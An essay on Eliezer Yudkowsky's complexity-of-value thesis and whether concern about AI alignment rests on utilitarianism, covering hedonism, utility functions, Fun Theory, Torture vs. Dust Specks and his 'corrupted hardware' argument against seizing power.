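# Yudkowsky on the complexity of value, and whether concern about AI alignment is utilitarian

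## Utilitarianism, utility functions and the posts in question

The complexity of value is the thesis that a full specification of human values needs a large amount of information and cannot be compressed into a simple rule such as "maximize happiness". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, argued for it in blog posts between 2007 and 2009, with machines in mind from the start. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity want. If what humanity wants takes a long description, a powerful system working from a short one could build a future that almost nobody would choose.

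Concern about AI alignment can easily be mistaken for a branch of utilitarianism, the moral theory that one ought to promote overall wellbeing, because Yudkowsky and his readers talk so much about "utility functions". Writers on LessWrong, the forum he founded, often reply that his posts on the complexity of value conflict with utilitarianism, since someone who thinks people value many things for their own sake can hardly believe that only happiness counts. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "utilitarian" means. The word covers at least five claims, and someone can accept some of them and reject others.

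### The posts and their dates

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, did not attend high school or college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between 2006 and 2009, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a separate community site. His posts from those years are usually called "the Sequences". In 2015, MIRI collected more than 300 of them in an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

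Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* came out on 6 December 2007, according to LessWrong's later rerun of the post. It argues against people who think they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. Yudkowsky suspected that he had encouraged them. Years earlier he had called an AI's overall aim its "supergoal", meaning only the parent goal from which its other goals descend, and some readers had gone looking for the greatest goal of all. He answers that a utility function need not be simple and "can contain an arbitrary number of terms". An addendum limits the post's scope to explaining why simple utility functions fail to capture human values, leaving how to build a safe AI for later.

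In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, published on 14 October 2008, Yudkowsky argues that humans should keep rules against murder and power-grabbing even when breaking them seems best for everyone, because evolution made human brains bad judges of such cases. He calls the result "still ultimately consequentialism", which makes it hard to read him as opposed to everything utilitarian.

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory posts, which include "High Challenge", "In Praise of Boredom" and "Failed Utopia #4-2", ran from December 2008 to January 2009. Fun Theory is his name for the study of what would make life worth living in a future without today's hardships. LessWrong's *Fun theory* adds the aim of avoiding the dreary utopias familiar from literature. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* places all the posts under the complexity of value thesis. *Value is Fragile* appeared on 29 January 2009, three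 days after the last Fun Theory post.

"Complexity of value" is the name of the thesis and of a later wiki article, not of a Sequences post. Yudkowsky and others edited the article, which took its present form on 14 April 2016. The 2007 post already says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specifies them would be long. *Complexity of value* turns this into a claim about AI design: within any acceptable way of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to write down a short list of preferences that would lead the machine to achieve enough of what is valuable. Quoting the article as a statement from 2007 credits the early posts with a precision that came years later.

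### Utilitarianism in parts

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, breaks the theory into elements. Five of them matter here:

1. Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are.
2. Welfarism: wellbeing is the only thing that makes an outcome good.
3. Hedonism about wellbeing: a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering.
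4. Impartiality: a given amount of wellbeing counts the same no matter whose it is.
5. Summing: the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

Hedonism is the only one of these that some utilitarians reject. Classical utilitarianism includes both hedonism and the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who exists in it. On the total view, one can improve the world by making people happier or by creating happy people.

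Each item on the list has respectable opponents. A deontologist, who thinks morality consists of rules, can say that breaking a promise is wrong in itself while agreeing with the utilitarian about which outcome is better. Egalitarians reject welfarism if they think inequality is bad even when it benefits some people and harms no one. So do people who think a forest has value beyond anything it does for anybody. Anyone who thinks we may favor our own children rejects impartiality, and prioritarians reject equal weighting because they hold that a benefit counts for more when it reaches someone badly off. Summing implies that enough mild headaches would outweigh one death, which utilitarians accept and some philosophers deny.

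Hedonism has two standard rivals. A life goes well under desire theories when the person gets what they want, and under objective list theories when it contains certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, in addition to pleasure. A utilitarian can accept either theory. Someone who rejects welfarism is no longer a utilitarian but can still be a consequentialist. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls one such position pluralistic consequentialism, in which the right act is the one that best realizes several values, of which wellbeing is only one.

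Hedonism, as listed, is a claim about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Yudkowsky attacks the stronger view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, which follows from hedonism only if one also accepts welfarism. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone who thinks it good that an evil man suffers punishment, precisely because it is bad for him. That person could be a hedonist about wellbeing and still think that some suffering improves the world.

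Value pluralism, its opposite, is the view that there are several terminal values, things valued for their own sake, and that none of them reduces to another. Pluralism is closely related to the complexity of value, but neither implies the other. A theory with two values, each defined in one line, would be pluralist but simple. A theory with only one value could still be complex if, for instance, only "worthwhile" happiness counted and nobody could say briefly which happiness that was.

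### What a utility function is

In decision theory a utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number showing how strongly some agent prefers it. The agent then ranks actions by expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the outcomes that might follow, *P* is the probability of each outcome given the action, and *U* is the agent's utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for example, the agent can compare any two options, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), then the agent acts as this formula prescribes for some function *U*. The theorem doesn't limit what the agent cares about, so even an agent that wants only paperclips can have a utility function.

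Hedonic total utilitarianism uses a different sum:

$$W(o) = \sum_{i} h_i(o)$$

Now *i* ranges over every being who lives in one outcome *o*, and *h* is that being's pleasure minus suffering over its lifetime. This formula contains no probabilities. The expected-utility formula sums across possible outcomes for one decision-maker, while the hedonic total sums across individuals within a single outcome. A hedonic utilitarian who faces uncertainty needs both and uses *W* in place of *U*, though the mathematics of choice doesn't require that substitution.

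*Types of Utilitarianism* illustrates this with a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. A utilitarian who counts every life equally takes the first option, because it saves 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 75. An agent that cares about lives saved at a diminishing rate, with *U* equal to the square root of the number, takes the second option, because its expected utility is about 6.1 and the first option's is about 3.2. Both agents consistently maximize expected utility, but they disagree about whether to value an outcome by summing the lives saved.

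### Two worlds

In one possible future, world A, ten billion people have friendships, knowledge and freedom, and live at pleasure level 10. In another, world B, machines stimulate ten billion isolated brains to pleasure level 11. World B is a modern example of an old worry about hedonism. Yudkowsky says that for an agent that cares about happiness but not freedom, the best outcome is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

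A second agent might have a utility function that counts total pleasure in billions of units, then adds 20 if people have friendships and another 20 if they have knowledge of their world.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Beings | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Pleasure level of each | 10 | 11 |
| Hedonic total, in billions | 100 | 110 |
| Friendship and knowledge terms | 40 | 0 |
| Second agent's utility | 140 | 110 |

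The hedonic total ranks B first. Friendship adds to that total only through the pleasure it produces, which is already included in the table. The second agent ranks A first, and its preferences are consistent. If the choice is between world B for certain and a gamble that gives world A with probability *p* and an empty world (worth zero) otherwise, the second agent takes the gamble when 140*p* exceeds 110, that is, when *p* is above about 79%. The hedonic utilitarian, who ranks even a certain A below B, would refuse the gamble at any odds.

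But this agent switches to world B if the brains are raised to level 15, because B then scores 150. Someone who finds that repugnant can use another consistent function, which counts pleasure only up to level 12 per head, so that B can never score above 120.

The second agent could rank the worlds this way and still be a utilitarian. The bonus of 40 billion comes to 4 for each of the ten billion people, so the same function can be read as an ordinary utilitarian sum in which every life in world A is worth 14, made up of 10 for pleasure, 2 for friendship and 2 for knowledge. An objective list utilitarian would endorse that sum. A pluralistic consequentialist could reach the same total while holding that knowledge is good beyond what it does for anyone's life. A preference for world A therefore counts against hedonism, but not against welfarism, impartiality or summing.

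Problems like the brains in vats also arise without hedonism. *Utilitarianism and its discontents*, a 2017 essay on the blog Thinking Complete, drops hedonic utilitarianism partly because of such cases and turns to preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences. But if satisfying preferences is what matters, one should instill strong preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a passion for having one's books in alphabetical order. The essay suggests that any function one chooses to maximize will probably peak at some extreme that human intuitions reject. This may also be true of the second agent's function. It ranks A above B, but nobody has checked which world it ranks highest.

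### Where the separation is less clean

The numbers 20 and 20 in that example set a rate at which friendship and knowledge trade against pleasure, and some pluralists deny that any such rate exists. If two goods are not comparable, the agent cannot rank every pair of outcomes, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions fail and the agent has no utility function. Eckersley applies a version of this argument to AI design in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that utility functions run into practical and conceptual difficulty when a system must pursue several independent objectives that cannot be reduced to each other, and in his subtitle he advises against giving an artificial general intelligence a utility function at all. Yudkowsky's reply to the simplifiers, that a utility function can have as many terms as you like, depends on the terms being combined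 into one number, an assumption many pluralists will grant.

There is, however, a well-known argument from utility functions to utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and those of an impartial planner meet the consistency conditions, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everybody else is. He proved that the planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an EA Forum post, calls this a compelling though not conclusive argument for total utilitarianism.

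Harsanyi's argument is a serious objection to the claim that the two uses of "utility" have nothing to do with each other. But the planner's impartial standpoint and deference to individuals are extra premises, and an agent can be perfectly consistent without them. As the EA Forum post acknowledges, Harsanyi's original theorem also allowed some people to count for more than others, and equal weights require a further assumption. The theorem holds the list of people fixed, so it does not settle whether creating new happy people makes the world better. It does not imply hedonism either. If the same ten billion people faced both futures and all preferred friends at level 10 to isolation at level 11, a Harsanyi sum with positive weights would rank world A first.

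There are still good reasons to connect utilitarianism with fear of advanced AI. On the total view, the wellbeing of all future people could add up to an enormous amount, and *Types of Utilitarianism* says this makes existential risks, which threaten that future value, one of the principal moral issues facing humanity. *Utilitarianism and its discontents* said in 2017 that mainly utilitarians had taken up the cause of reducing these risks. *Value is Fragile* opens with a claim that sounds just as sweeping: a future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". Unlike the total view's argument, which rests on how much wellbeing is at stake, Yudkowsky's claim rests on a pluralist view of worth. Which of the separable claims, if any, does worry about misaligned AI depend on?

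## Why Yudkowsky denies that all value reduces to happiness or any single principle

Yudkowsky attacks hedonism more directly than any other part of utilitarianism. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a November 2007 post, he recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told Stock he wouldn't take them. Stock said the pills would be so much fun that real science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

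### The pill

Yudkowsky asks whether people should care about the things that make them happy, apart from the happiness those things bring. Happiness accompanies so much of what people do that it is easily mistaken for their only purpose. For all value to reduce to happiness, he argues, happiness would have to be the only thing that counts in every decision, not just the most important, so a single counterexample defeats the reduction. His counterexample is taking an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the relief for its own sake, but it needn't be his only reason for taking the pill, or even his main one.

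Yudkowsky also argues that if happiness were the only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how anyone could care about other people except as sources of a warm glow. This argument is weaker than the one about the pill because it works only against egoistic hedonists, who pursue just their own pleasure. LessWrong's *Hedonism* distinguishes them from universalists, who aim at the pleasure of all sentient beings. Universalists can easily explain why a mother wants her son to be happy, but the pill is still a problem for them.

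Yudkowsky thinks full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who enjoys it. He doesn't claim that discoveries or artworks have value by themselves. He admits that he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere.

One simple way to write this is $V = j(1 + d)$, where *j* is the joy and *d* is 1 for a real discovery and 0 for a simulated one. At joy level 10, the real discovery scores 20 and the pill scores 10, while a discovery that nobody enjoys scores nothing. A fixed bonus for knowledge, like the one in the example of the two worlds, would give the unenjoyed discovery some value, which Yudkowsky does not. But under this formula the pill still outscores that real discovery once the pill's joy passes 20, and Yudkowsky says he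 would refuse a pill that was far more fun than science. Capturing his attitude requires a stronger rule, such as a ceiling on how much simulated joy can count.

Yudkowsky objects to fake joy even when the person never learns that it is fake. His example is the holodeck, the simulated environment from *Star Trek*. He would be disturbed if people fell in love there with mindless characters, even if they never found out, and he wouldn't enter one himself even if he could take a pill to forget having done so. He also values freedom in a way that doesn't depend on feelings, since he thinks a hidden puppet master can make an outcome worse even if everyone feels exactly the same. If he is right about these cases, some of what matters lies outside anyone's subjective state, so no definition of happiness as a feeling will capture it.

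### The man who wanted complexity

Two weeks later, in *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky extended his objection from happiness to any single principle. He describes people who want a superintelligence to maximize "complexity". When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they say the superintelligence would notice how complicated the relationship is and encourage it.

Yudkowsky objects that a machine searching for complexity would keep looking for something more complex even after finding something complex. He also thinks that defenders of complexity as the only value treat it as a means rather than the end. Someone who valued only complexity would praise a mother's love for the complexity it adds, and would stop valuing the love if the relationship became simpler. The defenders instead recommend complexity because it would protect the love, so they must value the love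 itself. Yudkowsky compares this to selling bananas as the one great moral idea, which is easier if you promise that bananas lead to better sex than if you insist that sex is good only when it leads to bananas.

This is too harsh as a general test. A physicist can defend a law of gravitation by showing that it predicts the tides, without thinking that the tides explain gravity. Similarly, a hedonist can cite the goodness of love as evidence for hedonism while holding that love is good because of how it feels. A better test is what advocates say when their principle conflicts with an example they cherish. Yudkowsky's complexity enthusiast never considers such conflicts, but some hedonists have done so and kept their principle. LessWrong defines hedonium as a uniform substance in a constant state of supreme bliss. An AI programmed to maximize happiness might fill the universe with it, and some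 people who expect this think it would be a good thing. They hold their principle sincerely, whatever else is wrong with their view.

The same post has a better argument, based on how humans acquired their desires. Evolution built separate "shards of desire" into human brains, including a parent's love for a child, a child's love for a parent and the love between partners. People feel each of these without deriving it from another or from moral philosophy, and nothing in evolution required them all to follow from one rule.

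### Frankena's list and the missing bytes

The later wiki article on the complexity of value starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The long list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, novelty and a good reputation.

Someone who wants to reduce the list to happiness might say that freedom, for example, is on it because free people are happier. The article responds by looking for third alternatives, other ways of producing the same happiness. A weak happiness-maximizer that could only nudge people might well nudge them toward freedom. A powerful one would stimulate brains directly, as in world B, and would have no reason to preserve freedom. Strong optimization for happiness can therefore eliminate freedom. Concluding that freedom is valuable in itself also requires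 judging that the happy, unfree world has lost something, and a hedonist will say that freedom was only a means to happiness.

The article then separates two propositions. One, the intrinsic complexity of value, holds that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The article illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human in a holodeck. When the programmers explain that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good, and it keeps asking questions because no answer follows from the ones it already has.

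The other proposition, incompressibility, holds that attempts to boil all this down to an elegant principle will fail. Here the article relies on counting. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them, it says, can be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true but absurdly weak. A byte has 256 possible values, and each short string can decompress into at most one long string, so the share of long strings with a 990-byte description is no more than

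$$\frac{256^{990}}{256^{1000}} = 2^{-80} \approx 8 \times 10^{-25}$$

or roughly one in a trillion trillion. (Allowing even shorter descriptions raises this by less than half a percent.) The article's figure of 1,024 is $2^{10}$, which would be right for a saving of ten bits, so someone probably confused bits with bytes.

The corrected figure applies to strings picked at random, so the argument is weaker than the figure makes it look. The first 1,000 bytes of pi look patternless, but a short program prints them. A hedonist thinks morality is like pi because one rule, that pleasure is good and suffering bad, generates everything that belongs on Frankena's list, and the rest is error. Treating value as a typical string assumes that the hedonist is wrong. The article partly concedes this when it says that no central demonstration shows every proposed reduction must fail. It relies instead on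 a strong prior expectation that they will, and cites failed reductions as warnings. These include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to derive all human values from the urge to compress what one senses.

Long lists sometimes have short explanations. The article gives the example of human brains, which natural selection shaped to find fruit and avoid snakes, but which went on to discover general relativity. They could do this because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses and updating on evidence, apply to factual questions of every kind. According to the article, morality has no such core. The evolutionary story about shards of desire supports this claim much better than the count of random strings does, but only as a claim about human desires. Whether everything humans desire is good is a separate question.

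Even human desires might have a very short description in the strict mathematical sense. The article describes a hypothetical computer with perhaps 100 internal states that picks out human values by simulating evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. The program would be tiny, but it would need impossible amounts of computing power, and creating and discarding those species would be monstrous. The article therefore limits its thesis to acceptable ways of building AI.

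The pill argument supports pluralism, while the conversation with the AI supports complexity, which is a separate claim. If the pill argument works, pleasure isn't the only good, but there might be just two goods, each easy to define. The conversation suggests that even a single good can be very hard to specify. That is a difficulty for hedonists too, because anyone who wants a machine to maximize pleasure has to say whether those tiny learning programs feel any.

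### Fun Theory

Fun Theory was Yudkowsky's attempt to describe what a good future should contain besides happiness. *High Challenge*, from December 2008, starts from video games, which don't always improve when they get easier. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of life, and that the aim should be to clear away drudgery so that people have room for work worth doing. Value then depends partly on how people reach a result. If one person earns a success and another simply receives it, and both feel equally good over their lifetimes, their lives have the same hedonic total despite this difference.

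In a comment on the post, a reader who had spent over 1,000 hours playing *World of Warcraft* attributed its appeal to clear goals, progress that never reverses, and a trickle of rewards so steady that playing felt close to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers. If that is right, some of what people love about a challenge is regular doses of pleasure, and the game supports Stock's view as well as it supports Yudkowsky's.

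In "Free to Optimize" (2 January 2009), Yudkowsky suggests that people may be better off in a world with improved rules, which they can understand and use to steer their own lives, than in one where a godlike machine answers their prayers. This develops his earlier point about the puppet master. The machine might well produce more pleasure, but he would still consider people's loss of control bad.

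*In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, has the most careful argument in the series. Yudkowsky counts boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and then asks what ought to be boring. He argues that playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever should be boring, even if the colors change slightly each time, but that breathing, thinking and changing one's beliefs in response to evidence should not. He thinks people should seek novelty between these extremes, in activities that teach them something they didn't know.

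Every agent must divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Yudkowsky argues that an efficient agent explores only while exploring is likely to improve its results, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a lasting desire for novelty. A machine that wanted only paperclips would research better ways of making them, cut back as the discoveries dried up, and then repeat the best method forever without minding. The same reasoning applies to pleasure. Suppose the best hour anyone has found scores 10 and a varied hour averages 9. Over a thousand hours, someone who can no longer get bored gets 10,000 from repetition and 9,000 from variety. A pleasure-maximizer would therefore remove its boredom and repeat the best hour, and variety would survive only if someone valued it for its own sake.

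Robin Hanson asked in the first comment whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want new things mainly as signs of status. Another reader answered that these people's lives change more from year to year than it seems, and that they would find the repetition of a video game unbearable. If Hanson is right, not all humans value novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. That wouldn't weaken the complexity thesis, because a description of what humans value gets longer if it must also record who values what.

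The series ends with "31 Laws of Fun", which condenses its advice into rules for anyone imagining a utopia. One rule is to picture a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while, instead of the moment when they hear the good news. If only total pleasure mattered, this rule would be unnecessary, because a machine that could adjust brains could make the thousandth day feel as good as the first, but Yudkowsky also wants people to have something worth getting up for that day.

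### What hedonists say back

Yudkowsky asked whether people should care about things besides happiness, and answered by describing what he cares about. The philosopher Toby Ord objected to this answer in the comments on the pill post. He distinguished psychological hedonism, on which people ultimately pursue only their own happiness, from hedonism about wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes claims about what moves people from claims about what has value, and finds both in the opening sentences of Bentham's main work. Ord thinks psychological hedonism is false and hedonism about wellbeing is true. He says a person can coherently refuse the pill and still have a better life if somebody slips it into their drink.

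This is a good objection, and the wiki article accepts its premise. It says that nobody can definitively establish the complexity thesis without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Its example is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Another commenter asked Ord what use a morality is if it doesn't motivate anyone. On a view like that, a refusal of the pill that survives long reflection is about the strongest moral evidence there can be. Someone with Ord's view can still accept the complexity thesis as a description of what humans value, while denying that everything humans value is valuable.

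Brain science doesn't close this gap, although Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) uses it well against psychological hedonism. Muehlhauser reports that wanting and liking run on overlapping but separate brain pathways. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more enjoyment when they get it. Rats deprived of salt for the first time want intense doses of it, although they have never found such doses pleasant before. So animals, and presumably people, want things other than pleasure. A commenter doubted that any serious hedonist relied on the claim that we want only pleasure. A hedonist might even cite the mice, because an animal that wants something more without enjoying it more is a reason to doubt that desires are a good guide to what is good.

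Ord gave three reasons for his own view in the discussion of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Almost everything people want for themselves makes them happier, and if they ask whether they would still want it without the happiness, they usually find they wouldn't. He also thinks that nothing can make a life go better without affecting the person's mental states. Finally, theories based on preferences count too much. A married couple who each want the other to do well would count twice, and a man who wants a Ferrari because he thinks Ferraris are safe would be better off for getting one. Ord suspects that only hedonism remains once we exclude all such preferences.

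Ord's first reason is about a case where the object remains but the happiness is gone, which is the reverse of the pill. It shows at most that happiness is necessary for a good life, not that it is sufficient. Yudkowsky had already more or less granted that it is necessary with the unseen screensaver. Ord's second reason would show that happiness is sufficient, but it amounts to denying the intuition about the holodeck, so someone who has that intuition will reject the premise. The third is an argument against a rival theory that Yudkowsky needn't hold. Ord said he was not completely convinced, only far more convinced than by any alternative.

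Other hedonists appeal directly to experience. According to *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, a cake is good only because of the taste experience it produces, while the pleasant experience is good in itself. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that we can no more be wrong that pleasure is good than that a red experience is red. Even if introspection had this authority, it would show only that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is.

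The intuition against the pill might be unreliable. A reader of Muehlhauser's post wrote that what people say they would do is next to worthless, and predicted that the streets would be deserted if a machine for perfect experiences were easy to get. That may be right, but people also give in to heroin without thinking it good. A commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky raised a more troubling possibility, noting that our ancestors had access to psychoactive substances, so it is no surprise that many of us recoil from being drugged into happiness. If that is where the aversion comes from, we would have it whether or not drugged happiness was bad. But evolution also explains why pleasure seems good, so a hedonist who relies on this argument casts doubt on the value of pleasure along with everything else.

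The dispute continues on LessWrong, where a post titled "For the Sake of Pleasure Alone" appeared on 27 February 2025. It links to both of Yudkowsky's 2007 posts and had a score of −1.

A hedonist can also agree that human values are complex and propose to simplify them. One reader of *Fake Utility Functions* recommended compressing one's morality into as few explicit values as possible, then studying the cases that the short version gets wrong. Often, though not always, this reader kept the short version and changed the old judgment. Yudkowsky himself thinks that dropping a value can improve a morality, since legislators who outlawed oral sex would have done better to say "whatever turns you on". But this kind of simplification could stop at five values as easily as at one. To get down to one, a hedonist would have to persuade people that losing real discoveries and real friends matters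 as little as losing those laws.

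## Adding up harms, and rules against doing harm for a good end

Yudkowsky rejects hedonism, but he adds up harms much as a utilitarian does. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (30 October 2007), he asks readers to choose between one person being tortured for fifty years and an enormous number of people each getting a dust speck in the eye, which irritates them just enough to notice before they blink.

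He writes the number as 3^^^3. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. A tower of four 3s already exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

Yudkowsky said the answer was obvious but didn't say what it was. Hanson replied that it was obviously torture, while many other readers found it just as obvious that the specks were better. Yudkowsky turned out to agree with Hanson. People still argue about the case. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends Yudkowsky's answer against critics such as Emile Torres, who ridicules it as moral arithmetic.

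### Shut up and multiply

*Feeling Moral*, from January 2008, has a less exotic example. You can save 400 lives for certain, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 people and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose to save the 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. But when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most prefer the gamble. Yudkowsky thinks a comfortable feeling of certainty is worth much less than a human life, so he tells his readers to "shut up and multiply".

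Switching between the two versions is a mistake, but an agent can consistently choose the 400 both times if it values each additional life saved less than the one before. That value has to fall a little faster than in the earlier square-root example, as it does with cube roots. To rule out such an agent, Yudkowsky needs the premise that the five-hundredth life saved matters as much as the first, which he states in a parenthesis.

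He makes a similar leap with hiccups. If a hiccup is bad at all, he says, then "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence" some number of hiccups must be as bad as sharks tearing one person limb from limb. That isn't so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the torture has a badness of 1,000 and that specks in *n* people's eyes have a badness of

$$B(n) = \frac{n}{n + 1{,}000{,}000}$$

which never reaches 1. An agent with this utility function would accept any number of specks to prevent the torture, and it would still meet all the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

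The trouble with this agent is moral. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the importance of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people there are elsewhere, so saving three lives is always three times as important as saving one. Under the formula above, a speck in your eye counts only a quarter as much once a million strangers have specks too, and it is hard to see why their specks should affect how much yours matters. This is a good argument for weighing a harm in proportion to the number of people who suffer it, though egalitarians can still reject it because they care how people's fortunes compare.

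Yudkowsky supports his case with research on how badly people handle quantities. People would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. When two Israeli psychologists asked for donations toward a costly treatment, people gave far more for one sick child than for a group of eight, although the target sum was the same. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that numbers don't matter. But they don't show that harms add up in exact proportion, because the correct rule that people are failing to follow could be a different one.

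A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* objects that adding up harms across separate minds creates "phantom suffering" that nobody feels. But no single person feels the pain of a million people's broken legs either, and a million broken legs are surely worse than one. The objection works only if small harms differ from large ones in some way that stops them from adding up.

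That difference is hard to locate. Making the torture 1% milder but multiplying the number of victims by a thousand seems to make things worse, and so does each repetition of that step. If a speck is a billionth as bad as the torture (another invented number), it takes about 2,062 steps to get from the torture to specks, with around 10 to the power of 6,186 victims, far fewer than 3^^^3. Anyone who prefers the specks must either hold that at some step no number of slightly milder tortures would be worse, or deny that if each step is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first. Some philosophers accept one of these claims, but both are counterintuitive.

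Another argument appeals to risk. One reader of the original post pointed out that most people would blink to avoid a speck, even though the extra blink must raise their chance of falling into the hands of a sadist by more than one in 3^^^3. So they should prefer a one in 3^^^3 chance of torture to a certain speck. If all 3^^^3 people have this preference, they would all choose a lottery that picks one of them for torture over a speck for each of them. Someone always loses the lottery, though, and a defender of the specks can say that this person's complaint outweighs what everyone preferred before the draw.

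### What multiplying commits him to

*The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* answers Paul Gowder, who had said that utilitarianism rests on intuitions too and that Yudkowsky hadn't argued for his. Yudkowsky agrees that it rests on intuitions, since he thinks there is nothing else to argue from, and asks which of seven possible meanings of "utilitarianism" Gowder has in mind. He accepts that harms should count in proportion to their probability, that two harmful events are worse than one, and that two independent harms of the same kind are exactly twice as bad as one. He also accepts that, for any grave harm, there is some probability so small that one should risk the harm to avoid a lesser one that is sure to happen.

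All four claims are about how to add up harms, and none requires that only pleasure and suffering count. Yudkowsky doubts the wording of the claim that good consequences strictly determine which actions are right. He rejects, without explanation, the claim that virtuous actions always maximize expected utility under some utility function.

Yudkowsky thinks the value of a single event can be complicated, but that the values of many events simply add up. He would rather hear music composed by people than by nonsentient algorithms, because he wants someone to have the joy of composing it, and he is open to learning that music matters in other ways too. But whatever one life is worth, he holds that two such lives are worth twice as much. He calls himself a utilitarian for this reason, "at least when" he is doing something overwhelmingly more important than his own feelings about it.

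This still asks a lot of people. In another chapter on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines someone who saves one child from a train, then refuses to save a second because they have already done an unimaginably good deed. He thinks a philanthropist makes the same mistake by spending $10 million on a disease that afflicts a hundred people if the money would be just as likely to cure a disease that kills 10,000. He says that when lives are at stake, we have a duty to do the most good we can, rather than just enough.

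He also insists that every value worth thinking about must trade off against every other, because thinking takes time that could go to something else. People who say that no sum of money is worth a life will accept the small risk of driving an extra mile to save $10. He adds that nobody calls a doctor at every sneeze, which amounts to refusing to pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life. Anyone who refuses that deal values a life at less than a quadrillion dollars. The example refutes the view that life has absolute priority over money, but not the pluralist view that some goods have no fixed exchange rate. Pluralists can agree that we have to choose and still deny that our choices reveal a rate.

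Yudkowsky nevertheless understands why people talk as if some things should never be traded away. He says that if the law leaves any loophole for torture, the government will abuse it. A flat ban might therefore do more good than one with sensible exceptions, even if torture would be right in some cases.

### Corrupted hardware

Nine months later, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky applied this thought to individual conscience. He begins with revolutionaries who think themselves morally better than the corrupt rulers they overthrow, and who then become corrupt themselves, without necessarily having planned to. Their ancestors had more children by doing the same thing, so people inherit a tendency to seize power for the good of the tribe and then use it for themselves. Yudkowsky calls a brain with this tendency "corrupted hardware".

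If he is right, the feeling that it would be altruistic to seize power is weak evidence that it would be. Invented numbers show how weak. Suppose that only 5% of power grabs would help the tribe, and that a power grab seems helpful to the person planning it 90% of the time when it would help and 60% of the time when it wouldn't. Then

$$P(\text{helps} \mid \text{seems to help}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 0.073$$

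Out of 1,000 possible grabs, 615 seem helpful, and 45 of those really are. Seeming helpful therefore raises the chance that a grab really is helpful from 5% to only about 7%.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule: for the good of the tribe, don't cheat to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. He chose this wording because, if the rule only forbade power grabs that *seem* beneficial, people would reply that theirs really was beneficial.

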